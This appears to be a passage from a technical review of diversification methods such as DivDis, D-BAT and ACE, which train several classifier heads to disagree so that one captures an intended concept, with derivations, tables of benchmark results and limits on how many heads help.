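| 0, 1, 1 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | none | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | none | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
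| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All five rules fit the two training labels, and each outputs 1 in four of the eight rows. The rule in the sixth column is a parity rule, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its features have the value 1. It matches each of A, B and C in exactly four rows, so any three of these four rules make a perfect list of three heads. Three of the four such lists leave out one of the features that the designer planted.

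The rule in the last column shows a different kind of failure. It matches B except when A is 1 and C is 0, where it gives the opposite answer. It agrees with A in four rows and with C in four. A list of A, C and this rule gets the same perfect score as a list of A, B and C, even though none of its heads captures B.

The penalty eliminates most lists. For example, the majority rule, which outputs the value that at least two features share, also fits the labels and outputs 1 half the time. But it agrees with A in six of the eight rows, so a list with both rules has a positive penalty. Of the 41,664 ways to choose three of the 64 rules, only 120 are perfect, including the intended list.

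The 120 sets of heads come from shuffling the six unlabelled combinations, so that each intended head gives one combination the output it previously gave another. Shuffling doesn't affect the training labels, and the heads stay balanced and independent because all combinations are equally common. There are 6! = 720 ways to shuffle, and dividing by the 3! orders of the same three heads leaves 120 sets. A stricter penalty that required the heads to be jointly as well as pairwise independent would accept all of them.

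There is also a limit on how many heads can be perfect at once. Write each head's answers as +1 and −1, and let ⟨f, g⟩ be the average of f(x)g(x) over all 2ᵏ combinations. Balanced heads f and g are independent exactly when ⟨f, g⟩ = 0, and ⟨f, f⟩ is always 1. Now let t be a function that equals +1 on the combination with all ones, −1 on the one with all zeros, and 0 on the rest. Every head that fits the labels has ⟨f, t⟩ = 2/2ᵏ, and ⟨t, t⟩ is 2/2ᵏ as well. Bessel's inequality, a standard result about perpendicular vectors, puts a ceiling of ⟨t, t⟩ on the sum of the squared values ⟨f, t⟩ for m independent heads. Therefore

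m × (2/2ᵏ)² ≤ 2/2ᵏ, which gives m ≤ 2^(k−1).

The parities reach this limit. A parity of an odd number of features fits both training labels, any two different parities agree on exactly half the combinations, and there are 2^(k−1) ways to choose an odd number of features from k. With two features, these parities are the two single features. The collages have eight, which are the four single tiles and the four sets of three tiles. Choosing any four of the eight gives 70 perfect lists, one of which is intended. Shuffling the 14 combinations that are free to move gives 14!/4!, or about 3.6 billion.

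On a task with two coordinates, at most two balanced heads can be independent. Lee and colleagues trained more than this limit, 20 linear heads, on their version of the task, which uses points on a plane. The boundaries spread over the whole range of straight lines that fit the labels, and one of them was the diagonal, which uses both coordinates equally. Such a spread includes the two intended rules, but it also includes many blends, and a person has to look through all of them.

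All of this assumes that no two features tend to occur together in the target data. If two did, the intended heads' predictions would carry information about each other and the heads would be penalised, while some other list of heads might not be.

### What the network prefers

The natural reply is that networks rarely learn parities. A head that uses the parity of three tiles must read all three and flip its answer whenever any one of them changes. By Shah and colleagues' measure, this rule is much more complicated than reading a single easy tile, so simplicity bias should produce heads that read single tiles and few that use parities or shuffled hybrids.

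Lee and colleagues provide some direct evidence from a synthetic task with three coordinates. They trained two, three and five heads and measured the correlation of each head's answers with each coordinate. The DivDis heads came much closer to relying on single coordinates than independently trained networks, which used a roughly equal mix of all three. This supports the reply, but the measure would be poor at detecting a parity, which has no correlation with any single coordinate. The collage tests have the same limitation. A head that had learned the parity of three tiles would score 50% on all four tests, the same as a head that had learned nothing.

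Even if the reply is right, the penalty does not select the intended features. It rejects heads that duplicate or partly copy each other, and which of the billions of remaining lists the network learns then depends on its bias toward simple rules. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) reports a similar dependence on the learning algorithm in practice, and adding more hypotheses did not remove it. The bias toward simple rules helps when the intended concept is simple, but it can keep a hard concept off the list, just as it keeps parities off.

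The ceilings on the collages show how this can happen. The calculation assumed that a network could read every tile perfectly, but the best CIFAR reader is right only about 69% of the time. A head that relies on the CIFAR tile is therefore wrong on almost a third of the source images, so the requirement to fit the source labels penalizes it, even though a perfect reading of that tile would match every label. If a head could compute the parity of the three easier tiles, reading each as well as its ceiling allows and making independent mistakes, it would match the source labels about 72% of the time. The unwanted parity would then fit the labels better than the CIFAR rule, and any head could fit them better still by relying on the handwritten digit.

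### Changing the preference

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022), a follow-up study, supports this explanation by changing which features the networks tend to use. It found that a penalty on similar gradients, used on its own, often produced networks that relied on one pixel or a few. Those networks counted as different even though they had not learned different tiles. With one version of the penalty, even 1,024 networks reached only 63.0% on CIFAR.

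Their remedy relies on the fact that real pictures vary in far fewer ways than grids of pixels can. They used unlabelled collages, including ones with mixed tiles, to estimate about 24 independent directions of variation. They then trained another network to model those directions, and added a penalty for any gradient that pointed outside them. The penalty applies to a classifier that reacts to one isolated pixel, because real collages almost never differ by only one pixel. Whole tiles emerged as features, although nothing in the design of the networks favoured neighbouring pixels.

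With eight networks, the best CIFAR score under both penalties was 62.1%. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad then removed the penalties and trained each network further on only the pixels to which it was more sensitive than the other seven were, raising the score to 67.4%. They then trained new networks on the combined pixels of several selected networks and reached 68.5%, against a ceiling of 68.6% in their set-up. The results for the other three tiles were also at or very near their ceilings. A short list can therefore include the hardest of the four features when the search has the right help, and DivDis's 53.4% does not show that the CIFAR rule could not be found.

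However, this help was specific to pictures. Giving each pixel to one network works well when every feature has its own part of the image. Truthfulness can't be separated this way in a sentence, because the words that make it honest or deceptive also carry its topic, tone and grammar. The combining step also used labelled images from the new setting to decide which networks to join, so some of the final gain came from information that the original labels lacked.

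The study also gives partial guidance on how many classifiers to train. The estimated number of directions sets an upper limit. On the collages, 4 to 24 networks gave excellent results, and the method failed above 24. On the Camelyon17 tumour images, the benefit levelled off at about 10 to 14 networks, close to the estimate of 12 directions. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad suggest that one could also train many networks and count how many fit the labels, but they leave a proper test of this to later work.

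The engineer could not learn from this count what the classifiers had learned. In an experiment with questions about photographs, three of the models gave the same answers to most questions while relying on different parts of the image, and the paper acknowledges that some of these ways of understanding a task may be incomprehensible to people. On Camelyon17, the best model for one unfamiliar hospital was usually not the best for another, so choosing a model still required labels from the hospital where doctors would use it. Testing the models on fewer than 1,000 labelled images, or 1% of the test data, gave almost exactly the same ranking as the full test set.

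## Counting every way the heads can disagree: the ACE algorithm

Anyone who trains heads to disagree has to decide how often they should disagree. DivDis works best when the heads conflict on about half of the target pictures, but real conflicts may be much rarer. In September 2025, Daniels and colleagues published ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which trains the heads to disagree on only some of the target examples and lets the engineer choose the minimum share.

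### Disagreement on every example

An older method pushes for much more disagreement than either of these. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced D-BAT, which first trains one model in the ordinary way and then freezes it. A second model has to fit the source labels while giving different answers from the first on the unlabelled data. For each unlabelled example x, the penalty is

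A(x) = −log [ p₁(0 | x) p₂(1 | x) + p₁(1 | x) p₂(0 | x) ],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for the classes 0 and 1. The sum in brackets is the probability that their answers differ. The penalty is zero when the models are certain to differ, and it grows without limit as they become certain to agree.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case where colour and shape both match the source labels, the first model uses only colour, and colour and shape conflict on every unlabelled example. The second model then minimises the penalty by using shape. In the cows and camels example, the unlabelled pictures would have to show only cows on sand and camels on grass.

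D-BAT also worked on data that broke this condition. In one test, each image joined a digit and a vehicle, and the digits in the unlabelled images were random, so they matched the vehicle only about half the time. The better of the two models reached 73.3% accuracy on the vehicles, against 50.0% for ordinary training. If the first model is already right about most of the unlabelled data, a heavy penalty can force the second into mistakes. Giving the penalty less weight can partly make up for a low mix rate, and the weights in these experiments ranged from 1 down to one millionth.

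Pagliardini and colleagues also argued that mutual information, which DivDis penalises, is "theoretically the wrong measure to use". They tested this on a version of Lee and colleagues' task of classifying points on a plane. With the horizontal line as the first classifier, maximising disagreement selected the vertical line as the second, but minimising mutual information selected a diagonal. However, they took unlabelled points only from the two quadrants where the horizontal and vertical lines conflict. Lee and colleagues had taken them from all four quadrants, where the two lines give independent answers, so each group's loss suited its own unlabelled data.

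### Disagreement on the top-ranked examples

To use ACE, an engineer starts with a lower bound on the mix rate and divides it among the disagreement groups. With two heads, there are two groups, one where the first head answers "cow" and the second "camel", and one where the answers are reversed. With a batch of 64 target pictures and a bound of 0.5, each group gets 16 places.

The algorithm fills these places by ranking the pictures. Suppose the first head gives a picture a 60% chance of being a cow and the second head gives it 30%. The probability of the pattern "cow, camel" is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the probability of "camel, cow" is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. ACE calculates both probabilities for every picture in the batch and selects the 16 pictures with the highest probability for each pattern. It then trains the heads to give that pattern's answers on those pictures. Pictures in neither group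 have no effect on the target loss.

Write the classes as 0 and 1, let K₀₁ be the k top-ranked examples for the pattern "0, 1", and let K₁₀ be the k top-ranked examples for "1, 0". The target loss for two heads is

T = (1/k) Σ over K₀₁ of [ −log p₁(0 | x) − log p₂(1 | x) ] + (1/k) Σ over K₁₀ of [ −log p₁(1 | x) − log p₂(0 | x) ].

Training minimises this together with the usual loss on the source labels, and ranks the examples afresh in every batch.

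The heads start with different random weights, so they already disagree slightly on some pictures. ACE makes them more confident about those disagreements, which then affects the next ranking. Training on a model's own guesses can reinforce early mistakes, so Daniels and colleagues raise the bound gradually from zero. The gradual increase helped a great deal when they set a bound of 0.5 and the true mix rate was low.

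Confident answers also move each head's decision boundary away from the selected examples, towards regions with few examples. Daniels and colleagues assume that the boundaries of human concepts lie in such regions too. That assumption is reasonable for cows and camels, since few animals look like something in between. It is less obvious for honesty, because many half-truths and tactful omissions fall between a plain lie and a full answer.

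### Which target data each loss suits

A loss is a proper scoring rule if the correct answer gets the lowest possible score. Here the correct answer is a pair of heads that reproduce the two intended concepts exactly. Daniels and colleagues worked out when DivDis, D-BAT and ACE give this pair the lowest score.

DivDis needs the two concepts to be independent in the target data. Let a be the share of target examples that the first concept puts in class 1, and b the share for the second. Independent concepts disagree at the rate

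r* = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a),

so DivDis is proper only at this mix rate. If both concepts split the data evenly, r* is 0.5, but uneven classes change it. In the paper's CelebA task, where the concepts are hair colour and gender, the condition holds at a mix rate of about 0.75.

D-BAT's penalty is zero only if the heads disagree on every target example, so it is proper only at a mix rate of 1. At any lower rate, the true concepts agree on some examples, and a pair of heads that reproduced those concepts with complete certainty would get an infinite penalty.

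ACE is proper whenever each group's bound is no higher than that group's true share. Heads that follow the true concepts then rank the real conflicts first, so ACE fills every place with an example that belongs there, and the loss is zero. If a bound is too high, there are too few real conflicts to fill the places. ACE then has to use an example without the group's pattern, and it penalises the correct heads for answering that example correctly.

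The proofs cover two concepts and a fixed data set rather than small batches. They also don't rule out other pairs of heads scoring as well as the correct pair. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training on the source labels is also proper in this sense, since the intended heads fit those labels perfectly. Two identical heads that both follow the ground also fit them perfectly.

### Results with two heads

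Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six data sets with complete correlation. Three are simple: clusters of points on a plane, digits joined to clothes, and digits joined to vehicles. The others are Waterbirds-CC, the CelebA task and a two-class version of MultiNLI. They set the mix rate of the target data to 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and ran each setting with three random seeds. Their main score was how much each method improved average accuracy on the two concepts over ordinary training. They matched heads to concepts using test labels, so the score measures whether the heads learned the concepts but not whether a person could choose between the heads.

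With a bound of 0.1, ACE did better than every other method at a mix rate of 10%, but its accuracy fell as conflicts became more common. With a bound of 0.5, it did best at mix rates of 50% and above and poorly below that. DivDis peaked at 50% and D-BAT at 100%. A low bound keeps ACE's loss proper at high mix rates but still lowers accuracy, probably because the heads train on only a few of the available conflicts.

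D-BAT's median score was low at every mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest this comes from data sets where neither feature is much simpler than the other. The first model may then learn a blend of the two, and the second model can disagree with that blend without learning either feature. Training both models at once might avoid this, but Pagliardini and colleagues found joint training unstable.

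Since so much depends on the bound, Daniels and colleagues looked for a way to estimate it without target labels. As the bound increases, ACE's loss on held-out data should stay roughly constant until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, then rise. This test gave a very strong signal on the synthetic image sets and a moderate one on Waterbirds and CelebA. But they chose their cut-off after seeing the true mix rates and test results, and the search takes many training runs.

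Splitting the bound evenly between groups works poorly when one kind of conflict is rare. In the CelebA task at a mix rate of 50%, one group makes up 49% of the target data and the other 1%, yet a bound of 0.5 would give each group a quarter of the batch. For the three realistic data sets, Daniels and colleagues therefore pooled the groups, ranking every combination of picture and pattern in a single list and taking the top entries, up to half the batch size, regardless of pattern. Pooling did better than separate groups on the unbalanced data sets and worse on the balanced ones.

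They also tested the methods on the original Waterbirds data, in which about 5% of the labelled birds are on the wrong background. The table gives the results with bird labels only:

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% ± 2.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% ± 8.1 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% ± 12.8 |
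| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% ± 23.4 |

ACE leads DivDis by 3.2 points on the worst group, which is well within the variation between runs, but the difference on the background is almost 18 points. That difference matters for a method that is supposed to offer a person both concepts, since the person might want the background.

The D-BAT result looks unfairly low. Pagliardini and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 88.7% on Waterbirds for the better of D-BAT's two models. They tuned the penalty with labelled validation data and chose a weight of 0.0001, whereas Daniels and colleagues used 0.15, 1,500 times as large. Daniels and colleagues chose theirs without target labels, as an engineer facing complete correlation would have to. Their result is evidence that D-BAT is hard to tune under those conditions, but not that it can't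 learn to classify the birds.

### What happens with more heads

All of these experiments use two heads, although the formula allows any number. F heads can produce 2^F patterns of answers, and all but the two unanimous ones are disagreement groups. That makes 2^F − 2 groups, which is 2 for two heads, 14 for four and 1,022 for ten.

The paper does not test how this growth affects training. Most of its experiments used batches of 64 target examples. The paper's formula splits the bound evenly among the groups and rounds down, so a bound of 0.5 gives each group 32/(2^F − 2) places before rounding.

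| Heads | Disagreement groups | Places per group, bound 0.5 | Places per group, bound 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,022 | 0 | 0 |

With six heads, no group gets a place, so the target loss has no examples. The heads then learn from the source labels alone, and simplicity bias will probably lead them all to the same feature. At a bound of 0.1, the setting for rare conflicts, no group gets a place even with four heads.

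Larger batches would help with the rounding. Six heads need at least 124 target examples to give each group one place at a bound of 0.5, and ten heads need 2,044. For batches that don't fit in memory, Daniels and colleagues describe running the network on the whole batch first and then calculating the gradients a small part at a time. Ten heads are therefore possible on an ordinary machine, though slow.

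Even when rounding leaves one place for a pattern, the batch may contain no example of it. Suppose five heads have a bound of 0.5, half of the target examples are conflicts, and all 30 patterns are equally common. Each pattern then appears in one example in 60, and the chance that a batch of 64 has no example of a given pattern is (59/60)⁶⁴, or about 34%. In a typical batch, around ten of the 30 places would go to examples with other patterns, and ACE would train at least one head towards a wrong answer on each of them.

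Some patterns may never occur. For example, if three heads follow the animal, the type of ground and the colour of the ground, two of their six disagreement groups require green sand. No positive bound holds for these two groups, so the correct heads can't get a loss of zero however large the batch is. The engineer would have to set both bounds to zero, and so would need to know in advance what the heads will learn. Real features often overlap like this, and the number of bounds to set roughly doubles with each extra head.

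### Pooling the groups

Pooling avoids the rounding problem because it selects a fixed number of top-ranked combinations from a batch (32 here), however many groups there are. Impossible patterns also cause no harm, because ACE doesn't have to fill them.

But pooling no longer ensures that every concept has a head. Suppose one of four heads follows the animal and the other three follow the ground. The first head then disagrees with the other three on every cow on sand and every camel on grass. If these conflicts make up more of each batch than the bound requires, they fill all the places and the target loss is zero. The engineer would get only two distinct rules, one of which appears three times. Separate groups would penalise this list, because some groups require the three identical heads to differ.

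Pooling makes the requirement much weaker, as the case of three features shows. Suppose again that all eight combinations are equally common in the target data. Since 64 rules fit the source labels, there are 64³ = 262,144 ways to give a rule to each of three heads. With separate groups and a bound of 0.5, 720 of these assignments have zero loss. They are the same 120 lists that DivDis's penalty accepted, each in six orders. Pooling requires only that the heads disagree in some way on at least four of the eight combinations, which 217,728 assignments (83%) do.

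Pooling can also fail with two heads. One head could predict "waterbird" if either the bird or the background indicates water, and the other only if both do. They disagree whenever the bird and background conflict, always in the same direction, so the pooled loss is zero. In the Waterbirds target data, about 40% of the images show landbirds on water and 10% show waterbirds on land. The "both" head would be right about the bird in 90% of the images, and the "either" head would be right about the background in 90%. These are close to ACE's averages of 92.8% and 90.7%. The worst-group score rules out this explanation, since the "both" head would get every waterbird on land wrong, while ACE was right about at least 70.9% in every group. On CelebA, such a pair would score 99% on both averages, so the average accuracies in the main comparison can't show whether the heads learned hair colour and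 gender. ACE with a bound of 0.5 also did well against the other methods on worst-group accuracy, which is better evidence that its heads had learned separate concepts.

### Disagreement over something else

The heads can also achieve a low loss by using a feature that has nothing to do with the task. Daniels and colleagues list this as one of ACE's two fundamental limitations, along with its sensitivity to the bound. Suppose the target pictures come from a new camera that gives some of them a blue tint. One head could classify every picture by the ground, and the other could do the same except in tinted pictures, where it would give the opposite answer. Both heads would fit the labelled source data, which contains no tinted pictures, and they would disagree confidently on the tinted target pictures, even though neither had learned to recognise the animal.

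D-BAT has the same weakness. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that it fails when distinguishing the source data from the unlabelled data is easier than learning a second feature. In their experiments, large networks were better at finding such shortcuts and needed a smaller penalty. Daniels and colleagues raise the same concern about their test on tampered measurements, where the target examples are also harder than the source examples. They suggest penalising differences between the network's internal representations of the two data sets, so that the heads have less information about which set an example came from.

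This kind of disagreement can arise in many ways with statements. If the labelled statements are short facts and the target data are long conversations, the two differ in length, topic and tone as well as in how people might deceive, and heads could disagree over any of these differences. A person who looked at a few conflicts might see that neither head was tracking honesty, but with more heads, there would also be more unrelated features over which they could disagree.

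As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct successor that tests ACE with more than two heads. A related paper from this year, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, attributes the lack of variety in learned features to how training works. Training has very little effect on examples a network has already learned well, so it doesn't push the network to learn further features. The paper reports large benefits on more complex tasks from diversity losses that don't rely on the assumptions of earlier methods.

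*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies a setting with more information than ACE has, in which an engineer has labelled data from several environments and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. If the spurious correlation does not change in distinguishable ways between environments, even unlimited data may not identify the right features. If it does, larger differences reduce the amount of data needed, and a few varied environments can be more useful than many similar ones. ACE has labelled data from only one environment, but variety probably matters for its unlabelled data too. A thousand more pictures of cows on the same beach would show that the animal and the ground do not always go together, but would do little to separate the type of ground from its colour.

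## What more heads buy: waterbirds and office objects

If two heads miss the intended concept, an engineer can train twenty or a thousand. The best evidence for training more is the test on points in a plane, where the boundaries of 20 linear heads spread over the whole range of lines that fit the labels. Lee and colleagues concluded that DivDis can cover the near-optimal set well with enough heads.

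This set is easy to cover because a single number, the angle of the line, identifies each rule in it. The lines that fit run from vertical to horizontal, a range of 90 degrees. Twenty heads with evenly spaced lines would divide that range into 4.5-degree pieces, so any line that fits would lie within 2.25 degrees of some head's line and disagree with that head on at most about 2% of the target points.

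With more coordinates, the same precision takes far more heads. Suppose each of d coordinates matches the source labels by itself, with positive values in one class and negative values in the other. A linear rule, which gives each coordinate a weight, fits the labels if no weight is negative. These rules make up 1/2ᵈ of all possible directions, while each head covers only the directions within 2.25 degrees of its own. Dividing the share the rules make up by the share one head covers shows that covering them all takes at least 20 heads for two coordinates, about 320 for three and about 34 billion for ten. Pictures have thousands of pixels, and networks can learn curved boundaries as well as straight ones.

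A short list can still work if training tends to put heads on the useful rules, because then nobody has to cover the rest. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, by a team at the Swiss institute EPFL and IBM Research, examines how much of the success of DivDis and D-BAT comes from disagreement and how much from this tendency. (OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning data unlike the training data.)

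### Heads that disagree and are all wrong

The EPFL team assumes that a network can fit the source labels while giving any answers at all to the target examples. Under this assumption, they prove that disagreement among heads does little to guarantee that any of them is accurate. For n target examples, there is a list of 2n − 1 heads in which any two agree on at most half of the examples, yet no head is right about more than half.

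The proof uses the Hadamard code, a set of 2n strings of n binary digits in which any two strings differ in at least half of their places. Such codes exist for certain values of n, including every power of two. One can flip digits so that one of the strings matches the intended answers. Every other string then differs from the intended answers in at least half of its places. With four target pictures, the list has seven heads:

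| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended answers | cow | cow | camel | camel | 4 |
| Head 1 | cow | cow | cow | cow | 2 |
| Head 2 | camel | camel | camel | camel | 2 |
| Head 3 | cow | camel | cow | camel | 2 |
| Head 4 | camel | cow | camel | cow | 2 |
| Head 5 | cow | camel | camel | cow | 2 |
| Head 6 | camel | cow | cow | camel | 2 |
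| Head 7 | camel | camel | cow | cow | 0 |

The condition in this proof is weaker than DivDis's actual loss. The mutual information term would penalize heads 3 and 4, which are exact opposites, and the class-balance term would penalize the two constant heads. But the result also holds under a stricter condition. Heads 3, 5 and 7 are balanced and independent of each other, so they get no penalty, and none of them is right about more than two pictures. Similarly, if half of 1,024 target pictures show cows, there is a list of 1,023 heads with no penalty and no head better than chance.

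The proof shows only that such lists exist. Real networks do not label pictures arbitrarily, so the EPFL team also examined which rules the heads learn in practice. They used the agreement score, which indicates how well a rule suits a kind of network. The score is how often two networks agree on new examples after being trained from different random starts on data labelled by the rule.

On Waterbirds, labels based on the type of bird had an agreement score of 0.84, while labels that were random on the new pictures scored 0.55. The rules that D-BAT and DivDis found with a network trained from scratch scored 0.89 and 0.91, so the heads had learned something systematic that suited the network at least as well as the bird rule did. However, their accuracy on the worst group was only 25.3% and 28.9%. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs,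 hardly changed the agreement scores but raised the worst-group accuracies to 59.1% and 81.3%.

A test on CIFAR-10 photographs gave a similar result with three kinds of network. The heads' rules had agreement scores of 0.81 to 0.90, but their accuracy was 56% to 60% on a task where guessing gives 50%. Training for disagreement can therefore move a head away from the easiest rule, but the head then tends to learn another rule that is easy for that network, so whether it learns the intended rule depends on the network.

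### The same heads on ten networks

To measure this dependence, the EPFL team ran both methods with ten learners, each a combination of an architecture and a method of pretraining (training on other data first). The architectures were ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a Transformer for images. Two learners had no pretraining, and the other eight had trained on ImageNet with or without its labels.

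The experiments used Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home, a data set of pictures of 65 categories of everyday objects in four styles: art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. On Office-Home, the learners trained on labelled clip art and product pictures and were tested on the photographs. Nobody had deliberately added a particular spurious feature to Office-Home.

The table gives results for six of the learners, each with two heads or models. The Waterbirds figures are worst-group accuracies and the Office-Home figures are averages. MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO are methods for pretraining without labels.

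| Learner | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, D-BAT | Waterbirds, DivDis | Office-Home, ordinary | Office-Home, D-BAT | Office-Home, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| ViT, ImageNet labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
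| ViT, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ViT, DINO | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |

According to the abstract, using the second-best learner lowers accuracy by up to 20 points, and the full results support this. On Waterbirds, the second-best learner was 10.5 points behind the best with D-BAT and 21.1 points behind with DivDis. On Office-Home, the differences were 17.3 and 14.8 points. How well a learner performed also depended on the method. The ViT pretrained on ImageNet labels was second best for D-BAT on Waterbirds but did worse with DivDis than with ordinary training.

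The Office-Home gaps are weaker evidence about disagreement than the Waterbirds gaps. With ordinary training and no second head, the best learner on Office-Home was already 14.7 points ahead of the next because it was better at recognising objects in photographs, and DivDis lowered its score by about five points. On Waterbirds, no learner scored above 35.6% with ordinary training, so the higher scores required both a suitable learner and a method that found a second rule.

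ImageNet's categories include many species of birds, which probably explains why pretraining on its labels helped the ResNet so much on Waterbirds. The network could already distinguish birds before the search for a second rule began. The network in the tank experiment had a similar advantage, because it had already learned from captioned pictures.

An engineer can't reliably choose the right learner from general benchmarks. The ViT pretrained with MAE had the highest ImageNet accuracy of these learners, but it was never the best on either task. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* overstates this slightly when it describes MAE as underperforming significantly in all cases, since MAE was second best for D-BAT on Office-Home, although 17 points behind the leader. DINO came third on ImageNet and failed with DivDis on both data sets.

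These scores also differ from those in the original papers. DivDis with the standard pretrained ResNet scored 70.5% in the EPFL tests, while Lee and colleagues reported 82.4% for Waterbirds-CC. The EPFL team used another version of the data set and turned off DivDis's usual random alterations of the training pictures, to make the comparison with D-BAT fair. Comparing the learners is more informative here than looking at any single score.

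Which network performs best can depend on the unlabelled data, even when the labels stay the same. The EPFL team showed this by using D-BAT on photographs from CIFAR-10. The intended rule divided the ten classes into two sets of five. The team added two spurious rules, one that suited a ResNet and one that suited a multilayer perceptron, a simpler kind of network. All three rules matched the source labels. In one set of unlabelled pictures, the intended rule always conflicted with the perceptron's rule and was unrelated to the ResNet's. The perceptron then reached 89.2% accuracy and the ResNet 56.7%. When the team swapped the roles of the two spurious rules, the perceptron fell to 55.4% and the ResNet rose to 77.0%.

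This is because D-BAT works best when the intended rule conflicts with the first model's rule on every unlabelled example. The team expects a similar effect with DivDis but did not test it. A learner that worked on one set of unlabelled pictures may therefore fail on another.

### More heads on the second-best learner

The EPFL team tested whether a longer list could make up for a less suitable learner. They took the second-best learner in each case and increased the number of heads or models from two to five. They scored only the best head or model on the list, as if someone always chose correctly.

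| Data and method | Second-best learner | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Best learner with 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, D-BAT | ViT, ImageNet labels | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 67.7% |
| Waterbirds, DivDis | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | ViT, MAE | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 79.2% |
| Office-Home, DivDis | ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 70.7% |

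The largest gain from adding heads or models was 2.3 points, in a setting where results varied by about ten points between runs. D-BAT's scores could not fall, because it adds models one at a time and keeps the earlier ones on the list. On Waterbirds, its third, fourth and fifth models each reached only about 45%. DivDis trains all its heads together, so adding heads can make the existing ones worse.

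The EPFL team then tried up to 64 DivDis heads on Waterbirds-CC, using the ResNet pretrained on ImageNet labels, and accuracy fell as the number of heads grew. They caution that training may have failed to minimise the disagreement penalty with more than about eight heads. DivDis averages this penalty over all pairs of heads, and 64 heads make 2,016 pairs. If one head exactly copies another, that pair adds at most 1/2,016 of a bit to the average, so separating the two barely lowers the penalty. The team suggests penalising the worst pair instead. The experiment is therefore evidence that DivDis, as published, can't produce a good long list, but a better loss might.

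The results with up to five heads are harder to explain in this way. But Waterbirds-CC has only two planted features, which two heads can cover, so extra heads could help there only by giving the search more chances to find the bird. The collages have four planted features, so they are a better test of whether a list is too short. Four heads did better than two on every tile, though they were still close to chance on the hardest one. The two experiments are consistent if extra heads mainly pick up features that are already easy to learn but did not fit in a shorter list.

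Rubinstein and Scimeca (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, report a more optimistic result about scale. Their method finds hard training examples during training and encourages the models to disagree on them, so it needs no separate set of unlabelled examples. They report large benefits on ImageNet, including when they averaged the models' outputs or weights.

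This counts against the general claim that diversity training fails on large problems, but it doesn't solve the problem of complete correlation. If the animal and the ground match on every training picture, a head that follows the animal and a head that follows the ground should disagree on a training picture, even a hard one, only when one of them makes a mistake. Averaging the heads also serves a different purpose from choosing one. It can make predictions more reliable when the models make different errors, but averaging ground classifiers won't produce an animal classifier.

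The EPFL team suggests varying the learners by using a different architecture or kind of pretraining for each hypothesis. This seems a better use of extra computing than adding more heads to one network, since a rule that is hard for one learner may be easy for another. The team did not test this approach, which needs more computing because the hypotheses no longer share most of their layers.

### The cost of choosing

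A longer list also takes more labels to choose from, but this is a small part of the problem. The bound from Lee and colleagues on the number of random labels is

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

with Δ again the gap in error between the best two heads and δ the accepted chance of a wrong choice.

By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that one head's error measured on m labels differs from its true error by more than Δ/2 is at most 2 exp(−mΔ²/2). The chance that this happens to any of N heads is at most N times that bound. If it happens to none, the best head also has the lowest measured error. Setting 2N exp(−mΔ²/2) equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound on the number of labels.

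The number of heads appears inside a logarithm, while the gap appears as a square. With δ = 0.05, the bound gives these numbers of labels:

| Heads | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 220 | about 22,000 |
| 10 | about 300 | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | about 530 | about 53,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 880 | about 88,000 |

Going from 2 heads to 1,000 multiplies the number of labels needed by about 2.4, while shrinking the gap to a tenth of its size multiplies it by 100. Longer lists will often have smaller gaps, because they are more likely to include a head nearly as good as the best. This is less of a problem than it looks from the last column, since choosing a head that is only two points worse does little harm. The same derivation shows that 530 random labels are enough to choose a head from 1,000 whose error is within 0.2 of the best.

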